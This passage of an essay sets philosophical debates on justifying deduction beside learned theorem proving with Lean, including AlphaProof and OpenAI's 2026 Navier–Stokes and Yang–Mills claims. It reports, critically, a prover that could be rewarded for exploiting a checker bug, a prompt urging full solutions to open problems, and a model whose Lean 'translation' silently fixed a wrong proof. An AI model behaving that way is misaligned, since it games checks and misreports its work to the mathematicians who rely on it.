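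### Whether anyone can justify deduction

Lewis Carroll, who was a logician as well as a writer of children's books, raised this problem in "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895). The Tortoise accepts two statements about a triangle:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

But the Tortoise does not yet accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks it to accept (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but still does not accept Z. Achilles then needs it to accept (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. This can go on forever, and Z never follows by the Tortoise's standard, because each addition is only one more premise.

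The usual lesson of Carroll's regress is that an inference rule cannot be just another premise. However many statements a reasoner accepts, it still has to move from the premises to the conclusion. Adding the definition of modus ponens to a language model's prompt gives the model another sentence to process, but it still needs a disposition to act on that sentence. A model acquires this disposition in training, a proof checker has it because someone programmed it, and people get it from evolution and schooling. The regress gives no reason to think that training is a worse cause of the disposition than the others.

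Haack (1976) argues in *The Justification of Deduction* that trying to prove the disposition is a good one meets the same difficulties as trying to justify induction. Bickenbach (2010) describes the dilemma in *Justifying Deduction*. An inductive justification would be too weak, since it could show only that valid arguments with true premises usually have true conclusions, and a deductive justification would be circular.

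The textbook defence of modus ponens is circular because its last step uses modus ponens. Suppose that A and A → B are both true. By the truth table for the arrow, if A and A → B are both true, then B is true. Therefore B is true.

Haack argues that an invalid rule can be defended in the same way. Her example, "modus morons", is the rule that A follows from A → B and B. The defence assumes that A → B and B are true. By the truth table, if A and A → B are true, then B is true. B is true, so by modus morons, A is true. If modus ponens may be used in its own defence, it is hard to say why modus morons may not.

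Modus morons has obvious counterexamples. If 6 is divisible by 4, then 6 is even, and 6 is even, so by modus morons 6 would be divisible by 4. But a counterexample will not convince someone who does not already reason correctly. In *Deviant Rules*, Sascha Bloch, Martin Pleitz and two colleagues answer Haack using natural deduction, a style of logic that gives each connective rules for introducing and for using it. A common idea in this tradition is that a statement should yield no more than what was needed to establish it. To establish A → B, one derives B from A. Given A, one can therefore repeat the derivation and obtain B, which is modus ponens. The derivation provides no way to get from B back to A, as modus morons would require. In her reply, *The Grounds of Logic*, Haack says that she never thought modus morons was a good rule. The natural-deduction answer explains what is wrong with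 the rule, but the explanation is itself reasoning, so it does not satisfy someone who doubts reasoning altogether.

*On the Justification of Deduction and Induction* (2017), by Franz Huber, proposes a way out of the circle. A logic can be justified only relative to some aim. Huber holds that a deductively valid argument justifies induction relative to one aim, and that an inductively strong argument justifies deduction relative to another. Neither justification is circular, because the aims differ. He does not claim to justify both together. Even if he succeeds, his proposal does not help defenders of the argument against learned systems, because deduction would then depend partly on inductive support.

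### Whether people would pass

Children learn to add and to reason from a finite number of lessons, examples and corrections. Taken strictly, the premise about finite examples would therefore mean that no school pupil could ever make a warranted claim about all numbers. Hume made a related point about adults in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He argued that the rules of the demonstrative sciences are certain, but we apply them fallibly, so our confidence in any calculation depends on how often we have made mistakes before. He observed that merchants therefore do not simply trust a long column of figures, and that mathematicians grow more confident of a proof as others approve it.

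The most natural reply is that people can see that a conclusion must follow, whereas a network only outputs it. This may be true, and it matters a great deal for the question of what understanding is, but such insight is a fallible reason to accept a conclusion. Frege built his own system on a few axioms that he presented as laws of logic. In 1902 Bertrand Russell used a short derivation that anyone could follow to show that one of them led to a contradiction. Frege admitted that this axiom had never seemed as evident to him as the others, but he had published it anyway.

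Another reply is that a person can at least give the proof and understand it, so the person making the claim has the warrant for it. This is a reasonable standard for a short proof, but mathematicians do not always meet it. Alpöge's published proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines, and Techno-Science reports that he does not yet understand all of its arguments. Brian Conrad, a mathematician at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release such a proof. If warrant requires understanding every step, neither Alpöge nor anyone else who relies on this proof has it.

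## Learned proof search with a formal checker

A learned system that is often wrong can still be useful in mathematics if a proof checker such as Lean checks every step of the proofs it proposes. A sound checker never accepts an invalid proof, however unreliable the system that wrote it, so people can rely on an accepted proof even if nobody has read it in full.

### Proposing and checking

Long proofs are hard for a system that makes occasional mistakes, for the same reason that large Tower of Hanoi puzzles are. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, a 1,000-step proof has only about a 37% chance of containing no mistakes, and a 10,000-step proof has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance.

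Suppose a prover has a 1% chance of writing a complete, correct proof in each independent attempt, and a checker tests every attempt, so the user can discard failures without reading them. The chance that 500 attempts all fail is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the chance of getting at least one checked proof is more than 99%.

Checking each step as soon as the learner writes it helps even more. The learner with 99.9% reliable steps can then replace a rejected step immediately, so it needs to write only about 1,001 steps on average to get 1,000 valid ones. But a valid step is not always useful. From x = 3 one can validly infer x + 1 = 4, x + 2 = 5 and so on forever, without getting any closer to the theorem. The learner's main task is to choose steps that lead toward the theorem, and its success depends on what it learned in training.

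Repeated attempts are rarely independent. Suppose a prover succeeds in 2% of its attempts on half of all problems, and never on the other half. Its average success rate is 1%, but 500 attempts at each problem will prove only about half of them. More attempts won't help with the rest, because the prover never proposes the idea they require.

The limits of training therefore affect which proofs a system finds, but not whether an accepted proof is valid. A prover that has learned a spurious correlation between the length of a lemma and its usefulness will miss many proofs, but it won't prove a false statement. György and colleagues demand that systems for deductive reasoning be right on every input. Here only the checker has to meet that demand, and it is a program that people write and can keep small.

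The guarantee fails if the checker has a bug, like the one in Lean's kernel that its developers fixed in July 2026. Training that rewards a prover for every accepted proof would also reward it for exploiting such a bug. A second, independently written checker offers some protection, because it is unlikely to have the same bug.

In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues present formal proofs as a remedy for language models' unreliability in mathematical research. They describe their study as the first large-scale evaluation of this method on open problems.

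### How AlphaProof learned to find proofs

AlphaProof is the most fully described system of this kind. Thomas Hubert and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an account of it in *Nature* in November 2025. AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean as a series of tactics, which are commands such as "use induction on n" or "simplify both sides". After each tactic, Lean returns what remains to be proved.

AlphaProof's neural network first learned from a large amount of code and mathematical text, then from about 300,000 proof steps in Mathlib, Lean's user-maintained library of formal mathematics. This taught it to suggest plausible next tactics. But people have written far too few formal proofs to train a strong prover by imitation.

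The next stage needed many problems but no solutions. In a process called autoformalisation, a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean, often in several versions, which produced about 80 million formal statements. The translations did not have to be faithful, because AlphaProof could also earn a reward by disproving a statement. For example, if the original problem is to show that n² + n is always even and the translator writes n² + 1 by mistake, AlphaProof can disprove the statement with n = 2, which gives 5. Lean checks disproofs as strictly as proofs, so the network learns something true about the statement it received even when the translation is wrong.

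AlphaProof then trained on these statements by reinforcement learning, using a method modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. The network suggests tactics and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A search program tries the most promising tactics in Lean, looks several steps ahead and returns to earlier positions when it gets stuck. If a tactic splits the goal into several parts, the search must prove all of them, so it scores the position by the hardest one. Whenever the search finds a proof, training makes the network more likely to suggest the tactics in it, and shorter proofs receive a higher reward.

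For the hardest problems, AlphaProof continues learning after it has received the problem. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalisations and versions with an extra assumption. For a problem about all whole numbers, the variants might cover only even numbers or numbers below 10. AlphaProof trains on these variants in the same way as before, and the improved network keeps attempting the original problem. The variants form a new training distribution around the problem, so the network doesn't have to generalise as far as it would from its earlier training alone.

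DeepMind tested AlphaProof on the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Human experts translated the problems into Lean, so the result did not depend on autoformalisation. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the contest's hardest problem, which only five contestants solved. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. The two systems together scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. They took up to three days on a problem, whereas contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

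### Proofs in ordinary language

One year later, a general-purpose language model did better without Lean. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), an experimental OpenAI model solved the first five problems of the 2025 Olympiad and earned 35 points, enough for gold. It wrote its proofs in English, used no tools and kept to the contestants' time limits. Google DeepMind reported the same score for a version of Gemini that also worked in ordinary language.

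A system that writes proofs in ordinary language doesn't have to formalise the problem, and people can read its proofs. But it needs a judge, and human and learned judges make mistakes. Suppose a prover writes 500 proofs, of which 5 are correct, and the judge accepts every correct proof and 2% of the wrong ones. About 10 wrong proofs will be accepted along with the 5 correct ones, so only a third of the accepted proofs are correct. On a harder problem, where only one of the 500 is correct, the share falls to about one in eleven. A sound checker accepts no wrong proofs in either case. Former medallists graded OpenAI's Olympiad solutions, which is practical for five school-level proofs. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers ten research-level problems, OpenAI acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review.

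These results bear on an old dispute about whether AI needs symbolic components, meaning programs that apply explicit rules. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that it does, and in July 2024 he cited AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry in support, since both combine a neural network with such a program. The 2025 Olympiad results are evidence that networks can find difficult proofs without symbolic help. According to The Decoder, Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's work, credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computation per problem.

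Those results are consistent with the narrower view that long proofs need a symbolic checker to be trustworthy. Olympiad solutions run to a few pages, so people could mark them, but OpenAI went back to Lean for its longer proofs of 2026. Using Lean also no longer requires a specialised prover. In a July discussion in the Lean community (2025), Justin Asher contrasted the older method of training on autoformalised problems with teaching language models to write Lean code, which lets them check each step as they go. The reliability that checkers provide therefore supports the case for hybrid systems, but discovering proofs seems to depend mostly on learning.

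### OpenAI's results of 2026

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on open problems in a document that, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), runs to 249 pages. An internal version of its model Astra found the arguments. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that people wrote them up with the model's help and the model then formalised each one in Lean. The company says that finding all the solutions cost roughly $2,000.

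A much larger claim followed on 8 September, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Whether their solutions can break down, or "blow up", is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In a blow-up, a flow that starts out smooth reaches infinite speed somewhere within a finite time. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* notes that this would show that one cannot always treat a fluid as a continuous substance, not that real water behaves this way.

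OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier-Stokes equations can blow up when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The official problem description lists four statements, and proving any one of them would earn the prize. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026), OpenAI claimed the two that concern blow-up with a force. The proof does not settle the case with no external force, which many mathematicians care about more.

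The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 纳维-斯托克斯方程证明方法被指与官方叙事不符* reports that about 10,000 copies of OpenAI's model worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours, then spent another 17 hours writing and checking a Lean proof. It also reports that OpenAI researcher Noam Brown thinks collaboration between the copies may have contributed less than 10% of the success. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prize for the problem, described it as "apparently" solved, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI*. The institute's rules require a long review.

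On 6 October OpenAI announced hundreds of further results in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company posed roughly 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 manuscripts in 372 families. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. Most results came from one fixed procedure and took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking time.

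Lean had checked only some of the proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had a formalisation. For the rest, a fallible judge had to separate good attempts from bad ones, and its errors mattered more because there were so many attempts. The instructions may also have encouraged the model to present arguments it had not completed. The blog post *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) quotes a line telling the model to present a full solution even if a problem was open. OpenAI warned that some unformalised results could have problems.

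Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three on 7 October because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the two others relied on. According to thezvi, all three belonged to a group without Lean proofs. By the time Techno-Science described the collection, OpenAI had revised fourteen other manuscripts to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs.

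The withdrawals illustrate the kind of error a checker would have caught, since Lean rejects a proof with a wrong sign wherever the sign matters. OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts in the first day, but we can infer little from that count about how many errors remain, because specialists will need much longer to read the others.

Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes the mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat claims that one copy of the model solved problems from a single prompt as unverified until others can use the model. His doubt concerns how OpenAI found the results. Anyone can check a published formal proof by running Lean on it, without access to the model, so the proof's validity does not depend on OpenAI's account of how it was found.

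Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes three more results that OpenAI announced on 26 October. One is a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which concerns the smallest region in which a needle can point in all directions. Another is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. OpenAI released the model's output for both so that experts could begin to study it.

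The third concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe the forces between elementary particles. OpenAI claimed to have proved that the theory exists as a mathematical object, which is part of another Millennium Prize problem. But it withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. In November the committee released its own assessment and Lean code for the result, which started a dispute over what the code proves.

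### A Lean proof that differs from the paper

OpenAI published the Navier–Stokes proof as a 166-page paper and a Lean proof, and described the Lean code as a formalisation of the paper's results. A reader would naturally assume that Lean had confirmed the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) tested this assumption by comparing the two.

A small example shows how a proof can go wrong. A user tries to prove that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and claims that p(x) equals (x − 1)(x + 1)² and that neither factor is negative. Both claims are false. At x = 0 the factorisation gives −1, while p(0) is 1, and x − 1 is negative when x is below 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither of these factors is negative when x is at least −1.

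Bastounis and colleagues asked ChatGPT, running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, to translate an incorrect proof of a true theorem into Lean. It returned a proof with the correct factorisation, which Lean accepted. The Lean proof is valid, but the original is still wrong. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" would wrongly conclude that the original was correct.

In the Navier–Stokes paper, they found a similar difference in Lemma 8.6, which concerns the equation

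(√2 − 1)·∂φ/∂y₁ + ∂φ/∂y₂ = F.

Here F is a known smooth function that is periodic in both directions and averages zero, and φ is the solution. The lemma bounds φ and its derivatives. According to the paper, bounds on the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are enough to bound those of φ up to order m. The closest Lean theorem requires bounds on the derivatives of F up to order m + 5.

Both numbers come from writing F as a sum of waves, one for each pair of whole numbers k. If the derivatives of F up to order m + 4 are bounded, the wave for k has a size of at most a constant times (1 + |k|)^−(m+4), where |k| is the length of k. Solving the equation can enlarge the wave by a factor proportional to 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives by a factor proportional to (1 + |k|)^m. Apart from constants, the result is at most

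(1 + |k|)^m · (1 + |k|) · (1 + |k|)^−(m+4) = (1 + |k|)^−3.

The number of pairs k with length about r is proportional to r, so the sum over all the waves is comparable to 1/1² + 1/2² + 1/3² + …, which is finite. With one more derivative, as in the Lean proof, the power is −4 and the sum converges faster.

The paper's bound implies the Lean bound, but not the reverse, so Lean has not verified the lemma as the paper states it. The calculation above suggests that the paper's version is still correct, and Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that it is wrong.

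In their second example, the Lean proof differs from the paper's in method as well as result. To show that two solutions with the same starting conditions are identical, both proofs limit a certain effect of pressure. The paper's limit depends only on the size of the difference between the two flows, and it relies on a published theorem about an operation called the Riesz transform. The Lean proof uses an easier fact about the same operation, so its limit also depends on how steeply the difference varies from place to place, and neither limit can simply replace the other.

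The usual procedure for autoformalising a proof makes the Lean proof likely to differ from the one in the paper. The system writes a Lean proof with the paper as a guide and revises it until Lean accepts it. As intended in propose-and-check, Lean accepts any code that proves the final theorem, whether or not it follows the paper's argument. If a lemma in the paper is wrong or hard to formalise, the system can find another route, and this counts as success.

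Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein* reports that OpenAI has confirmed that the two versions differ, and that the team needed two weeks of detailed checking to notice. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's explanation is that its models may have produced two distinct proofs, and Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

The study therefore gives no reason to doubt the theorem, but it shows that Lean had not verified the paper line by line. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof may offer no confidence in the written argument. This is slightly too strong, because a paper with a true conclusion is more likely to be right than one whose conclusion is in doubt. But mathematicians who want to reuse a lemma from the paper still have to check the paper or find the exact lemma in the Lean code.

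### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

If a theorem's statement is mistranslated into Lean, an accepted proof confirms a different theorem from the one intended. A mismatch in the middle of the proof does not cause this problem. Bastounis and colleagues give the simplest case, in which a translator is meant to write that there are infinitely many odd numbers but writes "prime" instead of "odd". Lean accepts a proof of the resulting statement because there are also infinitely many primes.

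Definitions can hide subtler errors. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number (counting from 0) for which x₁ + x₂ = n has no solution in natural numbers, and then defines r = 1/(n + 1). No such n exists, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is always a solution, so r has no meaning. But Lean's standard function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. A translation that uses this function sets n to 0 and r to 1, and Lean accepts a proof that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The code is logically valid, but it follows a convention that a reader of the textbook would not expect.

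Bastounis and colleagues build a general theorem on such examples. They show that no program can always determine whether the number exists in definitions like this one for arbitrary polynomials, even with a device that solves the halting problem (determining whether a given program ever stops). They conclude that faithful autoformalisation is harder than any computational problem.

The theorem limits perfect translators that must reject exactly the texts whose definitions fail. It is weaker evidence about practical translation, because a translator could include "such an n exists" in the formal text as a claim that still needs proof. Proving that claim would be just as hard for the textbook's human readers. Most mathematicians also prove that a number exists before they use it. In practice, careless translation errors seem a more common danger than undecidable definitions.

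In the spring of 2026, for example, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. It had used other AI systems to check that the translations were faithful. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who examined the code. One of them, Jack McCarthy, looked at a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements had been formalised, and he could not find a single formalised statement without a fatal error. These reports show that one learned system is an unreliable check on another's translation, but they come from critics and cover only parts of the library, so they do not give an overall error rate.

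A statement is usually much shorter than its proof, so a human reader can check it more easily. The reader must also check the axioms and every definition the statement depends on. Lean lets users add axioms and write "sorry" in place of a missing proof. Checking for these is quick because Lean can list the axioms behind a theorem, including any use of "sorry". Checking the definitions is slower. If someone defines a "regular flow" by conditions that no flow can satisfy, every theorem about regular flows is true but uninformative.

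The dispute about Yang–Mills is over whether the statement proved in Lean, though correct, solves the prize problem. According to the blog post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, the Lean code proves only "weak existence". A proof of weak existence constructs an infinite sequence of approximations and shows that some of them must approach a limit, without showing what properties the limit has. For example, any infinite sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 has a subsequence that approaches a limit, but this fact alone doesn't determine whether the limit is 0. The official description of the prize problem excludes weak existence unless other arguments establish properties of the limit, and according to the post, OpenAI has not supplied any such arguments.

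OpenAI had described its result as a proof of existence and as only part of the prize problem. If the blog post is right about the code, even that description is misleading, because this kind of existence does not count under the official text. Lean cannot check whether the description is accurate, because that requires comparing a formal statement with English.

### Accepted proofs that nobody understands

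Mathematicians read proofs partly to learn new methods, but a proof that Lean accepts can still be hard to read. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the Navier–Stokes proof is technically correct but have learned very little from it. James Maynard found it very difficult to gain any understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, thinks the paper could advance the field after serious rewriting.

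IT之家, relaying *Scientific American*, reports growing signs that OpenAI also did not fully understand what its model had done when it announced the result. It reports similar signs that the proof only superficially resembles a method of the Spanish mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which some experts had expected it to follow. This does not affect the validity of the Lean proof, but it makes OpenAI's description of the method weaker evidence than the code.

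Lean also does not check whether a result is new or whether it credits earlier work. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results of August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, although OpenAI had claimed the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade.

One proposed remedy is to have AI systems explain formal proofs in ordinary language. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* reports that within hours of the release of the Yang–Mills code, other groups were using AI agents to write and publish explanations of it. Such explanations could help mathematicians find the main ideas, but Bastounis and colleagues point out that translations from Lean into English need checking for faithfulness just as much as translations from English into Lean.
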